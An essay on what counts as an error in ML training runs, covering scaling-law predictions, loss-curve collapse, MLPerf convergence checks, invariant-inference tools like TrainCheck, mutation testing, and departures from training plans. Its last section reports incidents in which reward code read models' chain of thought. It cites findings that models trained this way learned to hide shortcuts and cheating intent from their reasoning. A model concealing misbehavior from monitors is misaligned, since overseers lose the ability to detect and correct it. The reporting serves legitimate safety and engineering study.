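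L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

L is the predicted loss at the end of training, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. Some loss would remain because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. A and α describe how the loss falls as the model grows, and B and β describe how it falls with more data. Developers train many small models and choose the five constants that best fit the results.

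In 2022 researchers at DeepMind published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For their Chinchilla model, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Two years later, researchers at Epoch AI refitted the formula to data they reconstructed from one of the paper's figures. With their constants, the predicted loss for the same model is 1.97, about 2% higher. The DeepMind team traced the discrepancy to a fitting program that had stopped too early. The reference curve itself had contained an error, and other developers had used its constants for two years to plan their runs.

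A made-up example shows why an error in the prediction matters so much. Suppose the formula predicts a final loss of 2.000, and runs that differ only in their random seed have a standard deviation of 0.005. The large run ends at 2.020. Its distance from the prediction is

(2.020 − 2.000) / 0.005 = 4 standard deviations

How strongly this loss suggests a fault depends on the accuracy of the prediction. If the prediction were exact and the noise followed a bell curve, a loss this high would occur by chance about once in 30,000 runs. But the prediction is an extrapolation, and a 1% error in it would equal the whole gap of 0.020. If 1% is the standard error of the prediction, the combined uncertainty is √(0.005<sup>2</sup> + 0.020<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 0.021, and the run ended less than one standard deviation from the loss developers expected.

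The same uncertainty can hide a fault. If the formula predicts a loss that is 0.020 too high and a bug raises the loss by 0.020, the final loss will match the prediction exactly.

Training more small models with different seeds would measure the seed noise better, but it would not show how far the formula is off at a size that nobody has trained. Even an extrapolation error of 1% matters at this scale. By DeepMind's constants, Chinchilla's loss would have been about 1% higher if it had trained on a third less data, so a fault that wasted a third of the data could go unnoticed within that error.

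### A curve that models of different sizes share

The formula gives the loss at the end of training, when finding a fault is most expensive. Developers would prefer to know what the loss should be halfway through. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that well-tuned models of different sizes follow nearly the same curve after a simple rescaling. For a run that is a fraction x complete, the rescaled loss is

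ℓ(x) = (L(x) − E) / (L(1) − E)

The value is 1 at the end of every run. A value of 1.5 means the part of the loss that training can remove is still 50% above its final level.

The scaling law explains why the sizes agree. Suppose developers divide a fixed amount of computation between more weights and more data so that the final loss is as low as possible. At the best division, calculus gives αA/N<sup>α</sup> = βB/D<sup>β</sup>, so the data term is always r = α/β times the size term. At a fraction x of the run, the model has read only xD tokens, and its data term is larger by a factor of x<sup>−β</sup>. This gives

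ℓ(x) = (r·x<sup>−β</sup> + 1) / (r + 1)

N and D both cancel out. For example, if α and β are both 0.5, r is 1, and a model of any size has a rescaled loss of (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 after a quarter of its tokens.

This derivation fits runs with a constant learning rate. Most developers lower the learning rate during training, which makes the curve depart from the formula. Qiu and colleagues trained networks with about 10 to 80 million weights on chess games and computer-generated images, and found that models of different sizes still shared a curve as long as they followed the same schedule. When the learning rate fell to zero, the rescaled curves of different sizes differed less than the unscaled curves of a single model trained with different seeds, in some cases for the last half of the run. This is partly because each run's loss is divided by its own final value. A run whose final loss is low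 by chance probably also had a low loss shortly before the end, so the division removes some of the chance variation.

The rescaled curves can reveal problems that the final loss does not. In another type of network, the team gave every size the same learning rate instead of adjusting it for width. The small models ended with almost the same loss as before, but their curves no longer coincided. *Abra* (2026) reports that six image generators also share a curve, with smaller differences between sizes than between seeds. It recommends checking for a shared curve during training.

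In *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues at the chipmaker Cerebras used the method on a family of language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion weights and caught a real fault. Their 1.8-billion-weight model was to be trained on about 420 billion tokens, or 234 per weight. Its ordinary loss curve, even when smoothed, rose visibly only after 90% of the run. When the team divided the curve by an estimate of the model's final loss and laid it over the 500-million-weight model's curve, they saw that the two had begun to separate at about 60%, more than 120 billion tokens earlier.

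The run separated from the reference curve at 60%, when the job had restarted on a different set of machines, and the team used this timing to find the cause. A separation at 90% might have come from repeated data near the end of the run. The team varied the batch size, measured how far each test run strayed from the reference curve, and found a numerical problem in the code that computes the loss. It occurred only when each processor handled certain numbers of examples at once. After the team repaired the code and restarted from before the separation, the run followed the reference closely.

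To compare an unfinished run, the team has to guess its final loss. They choose the value that makes the new curve fit the smaller model's curve best between 25% and 50% of training. This works for a fault that begins later, as theirs did. But if a fault raised the loss by 2% from the first step to the last, the best fit would be a final loss 2% higher, and the rescaled curves would coincide, so the comparison would miss the fault.

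### The convergence test in MLPerf Training

The rules of the MLPerf Training competition, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, include an expected pace of learning. Companies compete to train a given model to a fixed quality in the shortest time. In the closed division, which exists to compare hardware and software on equal terms, companies may rewrite the training program for their own chips, but it must remain mathematically equivalent to a reference implementation, apart from rounding. Dell's *MLPerf Training introduction*, written for an earlier round of the competition, lists approved number formats from 64 bits down to 4.

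Because the score is a time, a company could win by making the learning problem easier. To prevent this, the organizers measure how much data the reference program needs to reach the target and call the results reference convergence points. MLCommons' *Contributing* requires these measurements for at least three batch sizes, in 32-bit or bf16 arithmetic, with at least twice as many seeds as the number of runs a company must submit. Most benchmarks require ten submitted runs, so the reference usually has twenty or more. The standard deviation between seeds is mostly 3% to 10% of the mean.

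*Llama3.1-8B converges faster than the RCPs*, which psyhtest posted for the other participants, gives an example of this test. The benchmark trains an 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 from random weights until its loss on held-out text reaches 3.3. With a batch size of 32, the 20 reference runs needed an average of 215,040 training samples, with a standard deviation of 11,977. The submitted runs averaged 180,576 samples, and the checking program rejected them because this was below the minimum of 206,333.

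These numbers match a one-sided t-test at the 5% level, which gives the floor

m − t·s·√(1/n + 1/k) = 215,040 − 1.711 × 11,977 × √(1/18 + 1/8) ≈ 206,333

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the reference runs. Dropping the fastest and slowest runs from each group leaves n = 18 of the 20 reference runs and k = 8 of the 10 submitted runs. The factor t = 1.711 comes from a standard table and depends on the number of runs. If a company's program learned exactly as fast as the reference, its mean would still fall below the floor about one time in twenty.

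The submitted runs were far below the floor, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But failing the test means only that a program learned faster than the reference program. The company may have changed the algorithm, or it may have found better settings than the people who prepared the reference. Companies are allowed to adjust the batch size, the learning rate and the length of the warm-up, the early phase in which the learning rate rises. In this case the participants proposed two remedies that did not require anyone to find a bug. The company could lengthen its warm-up and adjust its learning rate so that the model learned more slowly, or NVIDIA could submit new reference points.

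For some results, the organizers have corrected the score instead. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* explains that if an entry converged in fewer passes through the data than the reference did with the same settings, they adjusted its time to reflect the expected number of passes. For an entry that needed 8 passes instead of 10, they would increase the time by a quarter.

The checking program is supposed to discard any reference point at which the model learned unusually slowly compared with neighboring batch sizes. Because of an off-by-one error, it did not recheck the previous point after discarding one, so some bad points remained and valid entries could fail.

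The test's main weakness for finding training faults is that it has only a lower limit. A bug that slows learning wastes the company's time, but the entry still passes if it reaches the target. That suits a race, where nobody gains by being slow. But most silent faults in training software would presumably slow learning or leave its speed unchanged, so the test would miss them.

Still, checking for runs that learn too fast is also useful outside competitions. If a mistake in the attention code lets a language model see the token it is supposed to predict, the loss falls far below any reasonable expectation, because the model can copy the answer. Developers may be less inclined to investigate a curve that looks better than they hoped.

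### Faults behind a normal curve

A curve can also look normal because developers check only that it goes down. Wen and colleagues describe such a case with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. Part of each layer consists of 32 experts, each ending with a square matrix of weights. When the training framework loaded the released model, it transposed these matrices, swapping their rows and columns. The program raised no error because a square matrix has the same dimensions after transposition.

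Training started at a loss of 17.08, whereas a correctly loaded model starts at 1.48. The loss then fell, and the run passed Plumbline's checks of complete runs. Those checks test whether training follows its recipe and remains stable, but not how high the loss is. An agent found the mistake by reading the conversion code.

A loss of 17.08 is far too high for this model. It means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 26 million. Guessing at random among the roughly 200,000 tokens in its vocabulary would give a loss of only 12.2. Anyone with even a rough expectation for the first step would have noticed the problem. The case therefore counts against checking only for stable training, but not strongly against using expected loss curves.

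Other faults are harder to see in any loss curve. Wen and colleagues found 32 silent problems, which did not stop, slow or visibly disturb a run. At least 16 of these were in runs that had passed the checks of complete runs. Those checks were the first to find only one of the silent problems, compared with 20 of the 29 problems that did stop, slow or visibly disturb a run. One reason is that a mistake in preparing the data changes what the loss measures. When a framework left the end-of-reply token out of the loss for GLM-5.3-Flash, the loss did not penalize the model for failing to predict that token. Another reason is that a fault in exporting the finished model occurs after the curve ends.

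Sometimes an error does affect the loss, but slowly, as with the wrong token lookups that took 4,000 steps to cause a 3% gap. Jiang and colleagues found that the gradient's overall size also stayed close to normal for many steps. A 5% limit would be no more arbitrary than a 3% one, but engineers would have had to wait even longer.

In 2025, Hugging Face lost about a trillion tokens of training to a fault of this sort. It was training SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, on a planned 11 trillion tokens. The loss fell as expected, but after about a trillion tokens the model scored worse on standard tests than its predecessor, SmolLM2, had at the same stage, even though SmolLM2 had only 1.7 billion weights. The team concluded from these scores that something was wrong.

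The team had tested most of the new recipe in small experiments. The main exception was tensor parallelism, a way of dividing each weight matrix among several GPUs, which the smaller model had not needed. To test it, they trained a 1.7-billion-weight model with the new recipe twice, once with tensor parallelism and once without. The version with it had a higher loss and lower test scores. Each GPU should have drawn different initial weights for its piece of a matrix, but the pieces started out as copies of one another because all the GPUs used the same random seed. The team corrected the seed and restarted the run from the first token.

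The paired experiment clearly showed that the fault affected the loss. The large run had looked normal because nobody knew what its loss should have been with different seeds on each GPU. The architecture, data and size had all changed since SmolLM2, so the old model's curve couldn't be used to predict the new one's loss.

### Alarms without a bug

Large runs also depart from their expected curves when nobody can find a fault. The best-known examples are loss spikes, where the loss jumps within a few steps and then usually returns to its earlier course. Google's researchers saw about 20 spikes, at irregular intervals and sometimes late in the run, while training the 540-billion-weight model PaLM in 2022. They restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data, and the spike did not recur.

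To test whether the skipped text caused the spike, the researchers trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, and no spike appeared. They concluded that a spike requires a particular combination of data and weights. As far as they could tell, nothing in the text, the code or the hardware was wrong on its own.

Marin, an open project led by researchers at Stanford, published a detailed log of a similar problem in 2025. The loss of its 32-billion-weight model began to spike repeatedly. The team first limited the size of the updates more strictly, but the spikes continued. They then added a step to the attention mechanism to keep certain numbers from growing too large. After that, the loss recovered and the spikes stopped. The original design was arguably a poor choice, but the program had carried it out correctly.

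In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot reported training its trillion-weight model Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, using an optimizer designed to prevent them. PaLM's engineers came to expect spikes, but one in a run like Kimi K2's would be a reason to investigate. Bergsma and colleagues point out that developers still rely on personal judgment to decide whether a run has recovered from a spike or needs to go back to a checkpoint.

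Comparing models of different sizes produces false alarms too. According to the same team, the rescaled curves coincide only if the models have the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of tokens per weight, and an optimizer that averages its updates over the same fraction of the run. Meta trained its Llama 2 models with differing values, and their curves do not coincide, but this does not indicate a bug. Even within the Cerebras family, the curves for runs with 20 tokens per weight differed slightly at the start, apparently because the warm-up took up different shares of the training. In the longest runs, the larger models' loss fell below the shared curve near the end. The team found this extra improvement only on the training data, and the loss on held-out text still matched the projections.

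### Expectations that contain the fault

All four kinds of expectation come from runs of training software, which may itself contain the fault developers are looking for. If a bug affects models of every size in the same way, a scaling law fitted to the small ones predicts the faulty result for the large one. The large model's final loss then matches the prediction, which makes developers more confident in a defective program.

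A correct program can even look like the faulty one. The gradient accumulation bug raised the loss in Unsloth's comparisons. Suppose a developer had fitted a scaling law to runs with the old code, then trained a large model with the corrected code. The large model's loss would probably have ended below the prediction, and the developer might have suspected the corrected code even though the error was in the earlier runs.

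The Cerebras team avoided this problem partly by luck. Their fault appeared only when each processor handled certain numbers of examples at once, and the 500-million-weight model had not been trained that way. If both models had been, their loss curves would probably have shifted together. Likewise, the SmolLM3 fault would have been visible against a law fitted to small models trained without tensor parallelism, but not against one fitted to models trained with tensor parallelism.

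A new recipe also makes old expectations less useful. A different tokenizer changes what the loss per token means, and cleaner data can lower the loss without making the model better. MLPerf's reference points remain valid because the organizers fix the data, the model, the target and all but a few settings. Frontier model developers change most of these things to improve on the old curve.

Expected curves are even less established in reinforcement learning. A 2025 study on scaling reinforcement learning for language models used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to fit S-shaped curves to the models' success rate as computation grew. The researchers could predict the rest of a run fairly well from its early part, up to 100,000 GPU-hours. But the height at which a curve levels off depends on the recipe, so a run can follow its early fit and still level off lower than it should. In the experiment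 with mismatched sampling and training programs, the reward with the standard sampler rose and then collapsed. A team that had never seen the matched programs do better could easily have concluded that the method is unstable on such a model.

People who rely on loss curves can reasonably answer most of these objections by saying that they use the curve to detect errors with little computation, and that few of them have offered it as a definition of an error. Bergsma and colleagues call a departure from the shared curve a diagnostic. At the same number of tokens per weight, their 500-million-weight reference model needed only about a thirteenth of the computation of the 1.8-billion-weight run, and they also used it for other comparisons. They used the curve to work out where to look, then found the fault in the code. The code was wrong because it did not compute the loss correctly, and it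 would have been just as wrong if the curves had never separated.

The reply is a convincing defense of the practice, but it is inconsistent with defining an error as a departure from an expected curve, since the engineers use the intended computation to decide whether they have found an error. The published evidence also doesn't show how well an expected curve works for detecting errors. Plumbline's 16 missed faults passed a check for stable training, often in trial runs of only 100 steps, and some might have stood out against a carefully measured curve. The Cerebras case is a single success. To learn how many faults they can detect with such a curve, developers would have to insert known faults into otherwise good runs, at several sizes, and count how many change the loss by more than the noise.

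## Errors as broken rules that any correct training run must obey

Developers have to predict a number to use a loss curve as a reference point. They can avoid this by stating only rules that every correct result must obey. For example, a route planner's user may not know the length of the shortest drive from Lisbon to Warsaw, but it can't be less than the straight-line distance of about 2,760 km. An answer of 2,000 km must therefore be wrong, while one of 4,500 km obeys the rule but may still be a bad route.

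One way to define an error in a training run is as a violation of a rule that every correct run obeys. Such a rule is a partial specification, which constrains correct outputs without identifying one. A single violation proves that the run contains an error, provided the rule holds for all correct runs. A run that obeys the rule may still contain errors that the rule does not cover.

### Checks with a known answer

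Developers know roughly where a language model's loss should start. An untrained model has no reason to prefer one token to another. If it spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each gets 1/100,000, and the loss is

−ln(1/100,000) = ln(100,000) ≈ 11.51

A real untrained network's predictions are slightly uneven. If its raw token scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the expected loss is about 0.5 higher, or 12.01. A first loss of 17 would suggest that the initial weights are too large.

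Gwardys (2026, *torchtest2*) included this check in a library of tests for new models and found that some widely used models fail it. When set up for 10 classes, the image classifiers EfficientNet and MNASNet start with a loss of two to six times ln(10) because their default initial weights make them overconfident. Gwardys calls this a questionable default, and the library only issues a warning.

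A model should also be able to memorize one small batch by training on it repeatedly. If the loss does not fall, something is probably wrong with the loss, the gradient or the optimizer. But passing this check is only weak evidence that training is correct. Gwardys inserted 17 types of silent bug into 103 models and found that a lenient version of the check, which required the loss to fall by 10% within 100 steps, caught 24% of the bugs. One type of bug mixed up the examples within a batch. The check missed it in all 94 models where it could occur, because a network can memorize scrambled examples too.

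### Related inputs and related outputs

The sine of x equals the sine of π − x, so a programmer can test a sine function at any x by comparing the two results, without knowing the correct value. Software testers call this kind of rule a metamorphic relation, meaning that two related inputs must give results that are related in a known way. The gradient accumulation bug broke such a relation by making the update depend on how the batch was split.

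Gwardys uses the rule that a finished model's output for one image should not depend on the other images in the batch. The library replaces the first example with a copy of the second and checks that the outputs for all the other examples stay the same. This check exposed a bug in GCViT, an image model in the popular library timm.

GCViT cuts each image into windows and gives every window a summary of the image it came from. With two images, A and B, and two windows each, the windows are in the order A, A, B, B. The program supplied the summaries in the order A, B, A, B, so A's second window got B's summary. The model's raw scores for an image, which had an average size of 0.21, changed by up to 0.01 depending on the other images processed with it. Correcting one function call reduced the difference to 0.0000003.

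The same test flags CLIP, a model that learns by matching images with captions. CLIP compares every image with every caption in the batch, so its outputs are supposed to depend on the other examples.

### Copies that drifted apart in BLOOM

An invariant is a rule that must hold throughout a training run. The 2022 training run of BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion weights, broke one. According to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, the run used 384 GPUs for about three and a half months, or roughly a million GPU-hours.

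The engineers used tensor parallelism to split most weight matrices across GPUs, but each GPU kept a full copy of the LayerNorm layers, which rescale numbers between the larger layers and hold less than 1% of the weights. The copies represented the same weights, so they had to stay identical.

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how copies of the LayerNorm weights on different GPUs came to differ. The optimizer was supposed to clip gradients, or scale them down when they were too large, but it clipped those for the LayerNorm weights only on the first GPU. Suppose the gradient is 0.4, clipping halves it, and the learning rate is 0.001. If each update subtracts the learning rate times the gradient, a weight of 1 becomes 0.9998 on the first GPU and 0.9996 on the others.

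The loss and accuracy looked normal. The differences would matter once the developers merged the pieces of the model into one file, which holds only one copy of each weight. They noticed the problem after 10 days, while investigating something else, and needed another 9 to 12 days (the paper gives both figures) to repair the damage. To measure the harm, Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model. Merging the copies raised its loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

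The SmolLM3 run had the reverse fault, in which pieces of a matrix that should have differed were identical. A usable rule about equality across GPUs therefore has to state whether it covers copies, which should match, or pieces, which should not.

### Rules inferred from example programs

Engineers could write such rules by hand, but training software changes quickly and the conditions are easy to get wrong. Jiang and colleagues built a system, TrainCheck, that infers rules from programs believed to be correct, such as official tutorials. It records the programs' function calls and the changing state of the model and optimizer. To save space, it stores a short fingerprint of each array instead of the numbers. It then looks for five kinds of relation in the record:

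| Relation | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Two values are equal | Copies of a LayerNorm weight match on all GPUs |
| One event happens during another | An optimizer step changes the weights |
| Calls come in a fixed order | The program clears old gradients before computing new ones |
| An argument is the same, or different, in every call | All GPUs exchange data with the same settings |
| A call's output meets a condition | A preprocessing step returns as many examples as it received |

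For each possible rule, TrainCheck looks for a condition that is true in every case where the relation held and in no case where it failed. The paper gives a simplified example with one pair of equal weights and two pairs of unequal ones. The equal weights were in GPU memory, belonged to different members of a tensor-parallel group, and were labeled as not split. The unequal weights were also in GPU memory, so TrainCheck drops that condition. The remaining rule is that unsplit weights must be equal across the group. If no condition separates the cases, TrainCheck discards the rule.

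A simpler method would keep only relations that hold most of the time. It would have discarded this rule, because weights in the recorded run were equal in only one case for every 38 in which they differed.

TrainCheck learned the rule from a two-GPU training run that used a different number format and optimizer. In a reproduction of the BLOOM bug, the optimizer first clipped gradients in the second step, and TrainCheck reported the mismatch in the third. A difference of 0.00000001 in a single value is enough to trigger a report.

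Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real silent errors. It detected 18, all within one training step of the fault taking effect, and its reports identified the exact cause of 10. Detectors that watched the loss, accuracy and gradient size for spikes, stalled progress or unusual values found two errors between them. One error TrainCheck caught was that the preprocessing code for Pixtral, an image-and-text model, returned only the first example of each batch. TrainCheck had learned the rule this broke from an example program for a different model.

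These results are strong, but the test was somewhat favorable. The team chose the five relations by studying real silent errors, and six of the 20 test cases came from that study. They also picked example programs that suited each error's framework. The average detection rate for the 18 errors fell to 76% when they used five randomly drawn tutorials instead, and was 91% when they used just two earlier runs of the same program under other settings.

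The team counted false alarms on 63 programs without known bugs. The false-positive rate stayed below 2% when TrainCheck learned from five or six programs of the same type, and below 5% with two or three. But in one actual investigation, where the team used rules from a single example program, 48 of the 100 violations TrainCheck reported were irrelevant. More than half of the irrelevant ones concerned the absence of ReLU, a function the model was never meant to use.

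Checking 100 rules usually slows training by less than 2%. TrainCheck cannot inspect code that PyTorch's compiler has optimized, or code in languages other than Python. Li and colleagues studied silent bugs in that compiler and note that most earlier research, including TrainCheck, has focused on users' programs and software libraries.

### Checks before a run begins

Researchers had been writing rules for training programs by hand for years. *TFCheck* (2019) tested a set of them on 15 faulty programs, most with artificial faults. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022), in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, presented a larger system, TheDeepChecker. It checks the data, initial weights and first loss, then has the program fit a single batch, then monitors the full training. They argued that a model's accuracy cannot show whether its training program has a bug, because nobody knows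 how accurate the model ought to be. On artificial and real faulty programs, TheDeepChecker covered more kinds of bug than Amazon's SageMaker Debugger, which applied its rules to training logs.

Gwardys's torchtest2 runs up to 18 such checks in about a second, using only a model and one batch. Gwardys froze the library and then tested it on 191 models not used to develop it. It detected 78% of the inserted bugs, compared with 48% for a program that monitored 100 training steps. It also reported a failure for 11 of the models before any bugs were inserted.

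Gwardys also examined two collections of real bugs, nine silent ones from Stack Overflow and 18 of TrainCheck's 20 errors. Only three in each collection were of a kind that torchtest2 could detect. Most of the others were in the training loop, the data handling or the distributed software, none of which exists yet when someone tests a new model on one batch. The 78% therefore measures how well the library finds bugs inside a model, and those are a minority of the silent bugs in both collections.

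### A statistical rule for faulty programs

Accuracy varies between correct runs, so a rule about accuracy has to apply to groups of runs. Jahangirova and Tonella (2019) developed such a rule for mutation testing, in which engineers insert small faults into a program to check whether their tests detect them. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, they pointed out that the usual comparison of one original with one altered program fails for neural networks, because training the original program twice also produces networks that behave differently. They proposed training both programs many times and testing whether the difference in accuracy is larger than chance would explain.

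*DeepCrime* (2021) defines 35 kinds of artificial fault modeled on real ones. According to *DeepMetis* (2021), the DeepCrime tool implements 24 of them and applies this statistical test, by default training the original and each altered version 20 times. An altered program counts as detectably different if

p < 0.05 and d ≥ 0.5

Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the alteration had no effect. The effect size d is the difference in mean accuracy divided by the standard deviation between runs.

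Suppose the original program averages 97.0% and the altered one 96.9%, both with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, so the effect size d is 0.5. With 20 runs of each, a standard t-test gives p ≈ 0.12, and the altered program counts as correct. With 100 runs of each and the same averages, p is about 0.0005, and it counts as faulty.

The effect-size threshold matters only when there are enough runs. With 20 runs of each program, p falls below 0.05 only if d is at least 0.64, so a threshold of 0.5 never changes the verdict. With 100 runs, p falls below 0.05 once d reaches 0.28, so the verdict for any d between 0.28 and 0.5 depends on the chosen threshold. *MuFF* (2025) uses the same definition, with both thresholds fixed in advance.

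The verdict also depends on which runs the engineers happen to compare. Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, trained 200 networks on images of handwritten digits with the original program. They trained 200 more for each of five altered versions, which left out part of the training data. They then repeatedly drew 20 networks from each of two groups and applied DeepCrime's test:

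| Training data left out | Share of comparisons that found a difference |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 3.12% | 13% |
| 9.29% | 45% |
| 12.38% | 47% |
| 18.57% | 85% |
| 30.93% | 100% |

Two teams that tested a program missing 9% of its data could easily reach opposite verdicts. The 6% for the unaltered program is close to the 5% false positive rate that the threshold for p allows by design. Tambon and colleagues suggest reporting the probability of a positive verdict instead of a yes or no. That is more informative, but a probability of 45% does not show whether leaving out the data was an error. It was an error if the developers meant to use all the data, even if the accuracy never changed.

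Nobody can apply the test to a frontier model. Forty runs the size of BLOOM's would take about 40 million GPU-hours, or nearly 12 years on the original 384 GPUs. Developers can repeat small runs, but a small run can reproduce a fault like BLOOM's only if it uses tensor parallelism. Even then, the accuracy may look normal until someone merges the copies.

The definition also assumes that the original program is correct. A new learning rate can change the accuracy distribution as much as a bug can, so a significant difference shows only that the change had an effect.

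### Legitimate programs that break the rules

Even the rule that exposed the BLOOM fault does not hold for all correct runs. In local SGD, groups of GPUs train separate copies of a model for many steps and average them only occasionally to reduce communication, so the copies normally differ between averages. The rule about clearing old gradients also has exceptions, because gradient accumulation keeps them until the last small batch. TrainCheck could learn when each rule applies from examples of both practices, but there are no examples yet for a new method.

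Gwardys found four language models whose outputs did not depend on the attention mask, the input that marks which tokens are only padding. In three of them this was a defect, because padding changed their predictions. The fourth, FNet, has no attention mechanism by design. All four broke the same rule in the same way, and Gwardys could distinguish the defects from the design choice only by knowing what the designers intended.

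People can also disagree about whether a violation matters. An optimizer step should change the weights. When rounding erased 92% of the sampled updates, Amazon's engineers counted it as a silent fault. torchtest2 reported a failure when updates vanished in part of EdgeNeXt, an image model whose design makes some gradients extremely small, but Gwardys judged that report a false alarm and downgraded it to a warning.

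Inferred rules can also preserve old bugs. Jiang and colleagues write that invariants "must match precisely with the actual implementation, not just high-level intent." This makes the rules easy to check but also ties them to what the example programs do. If TrainCheck had inferred a rule about the loss from libraries with the gradient accumulation bug, the check would have passed the faulty programs and might have flagged a corrected one.

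Developers can reduce this risk by asking why a rule should hold. BLOOM's copies of each LayerNorm layer had to be equal because the design treated them as a single layer, stored several times. There is no comparable reason why every model must call ReLU. A violation proves an error only if the rule can be justified in this way, usually from the intended algorithm.

### Faults that break no known rule

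One of the two errors that TrainCheck missed made a program miscalculate how many training steps to take and stop early. Every step it took was correct, but the program was still wrong because its user had asked for more training. TrainCheck had no rule for this error because it does not track ordinary numbers such as a step count.

If a bug is a departure from what a program is required to do, it can exist without a test to detect it, and often there is no such test. Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2022) collected 62 bugs from GitHub for *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* and found that the projects' own tests could verify only about 13% of the fixes.

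Defenders of the rule-based view could say that an error is a violation of any rule that correct runs must obey, known or unknown. This definition correctly counts BLOOM's run as having an error during the 10 days when its copies were wrong but no one had compared them. If only known rules counted, the run would have been free of errors until someone thought of the comparison. But if unknown rules count, developers can no longer use the definition to recognize errors, because they would first have to know which runs are correct, and they were supposed to use the rules to determine that.

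## Errors as departures from the training plan or the wanted behaviour

The program that stopped training early was wrong only because its user had asked for more steps. Before a frontier run, developers decide which datasets to use, how long to train, what the reward may depend on and what to keep out of training. These decisions make up the training plan. An error could then be any departure from the plan, even if every program ran as written and all the numbers looked normal.

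The training plan includes choices that the intended algorithm leaves open. GRPO's formula turns rewards into weight changes in the same way whether the rewards are for correct mathematics or for politeness, so the developers have to decide which to reward.

Suppose a plan lists ten datasets for fine-tuning, but a typo in a settings file drops one that contains examples of the model refusing dangerous requests. The program loads the other nine, computes the loss on them correctly and updates the weights by the right formula. An exact replay would drop the same dataset. The loss might end lower than it should if the missing examples were hard to predict. Engineers could discover the omission only by comparing the run with the plan, or by noticing later that the model complies with requests it should refuse.

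### Reward code that read the models' reasoning

Several AI companies have departed from their training plans in the same way. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. People and monitoring programs read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs that a model is cheating or planning something harmful. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers penalized a model for "bad thoughts". Most of the misbehavior continued, and the model learned to hide its intent. OpenAI therefore recommended against putting strong training pressure on the reasoning of frontier models.

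To follow this advice, developers have to keep the model's reasoning out of the reward code's input. Suppose a model solves a task twice with the same forbidden shortcut but mentions the shortcut in its reasoning only the first time. Reward code that receives only the final answers gives both attempts 0.8. If a grader (a language model that scores the work) also receives the reasoning, it might give them 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is then 0.7 and the standard deviation 0.1, so GRPO's formula gives the attempts advantages of −1 and +1. Training makes the first attempt less likely, including the words that revealed the shortcut. The model therefore learns not to mention shortcuts, even though each calculation is correct.

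Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), published with the model Claude Mythos Preview, reports an error of this kind. Reinforcement learning takes place in environments, each of which combines tasks with the software that runs and scores them. In some environments, a technical error gave the reward code access to the model's reasoning, or chain of thought. Anthropic's stated policy is not to train against any monitoring of the chain of thought. The error affected about 8% of episodes, or attempts at a task, all in three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It had also affected the training of at least two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without being noticed. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly had some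 effect on the model's ability to keep secrets.

OpenAI disclosed a similar fault later in 2026. According to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, graders had access to the reasoning of several recent models during part of their training. The models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found the fault after releasing the models, when it scanned past training runs with a system it had built to detect such access automatically. OpenAI's measure of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training.

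*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Google's policy is not to penalize what a model writes there. Google's researchers later analyzed the run to estimate the effect of such training, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes their results. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, while mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning.

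In Google's run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so a developer who watched only that language would have been pleased. The reward code applied its formula correctly to the text it received, and the error was in the decision about which text to give it.

### The same exposure under different plans

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* compares the Mythos Preview error with earlier incidents at Anthropic. A separate technical error in training Opus 4.6 exposed the model's reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. The reasoning of Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, also reached its training signal, but Redwood Research attributes this to unclear priorities, because Anthropic apparently had not decided whether to avoid such training.

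If an error is a departure from the plan and Redwood is right about the priorities, exposing the reasoning was an error for Mythos Preview but not for Opus 4. The pipeline may have done much the same thing in both cases. Anthropic's April report offers an even closer comparison, since it lists two exceptions to the policy against training on reasoning. One is the technical error. The other is that Anthropic selected some fine-tuning examples, based on transcripts from earlier models, with filters that could read the reasoning. Both can influence what a model writes in its reasoning, but Anthropic calls only the first an error, presumably because it set up the filters on purpose.

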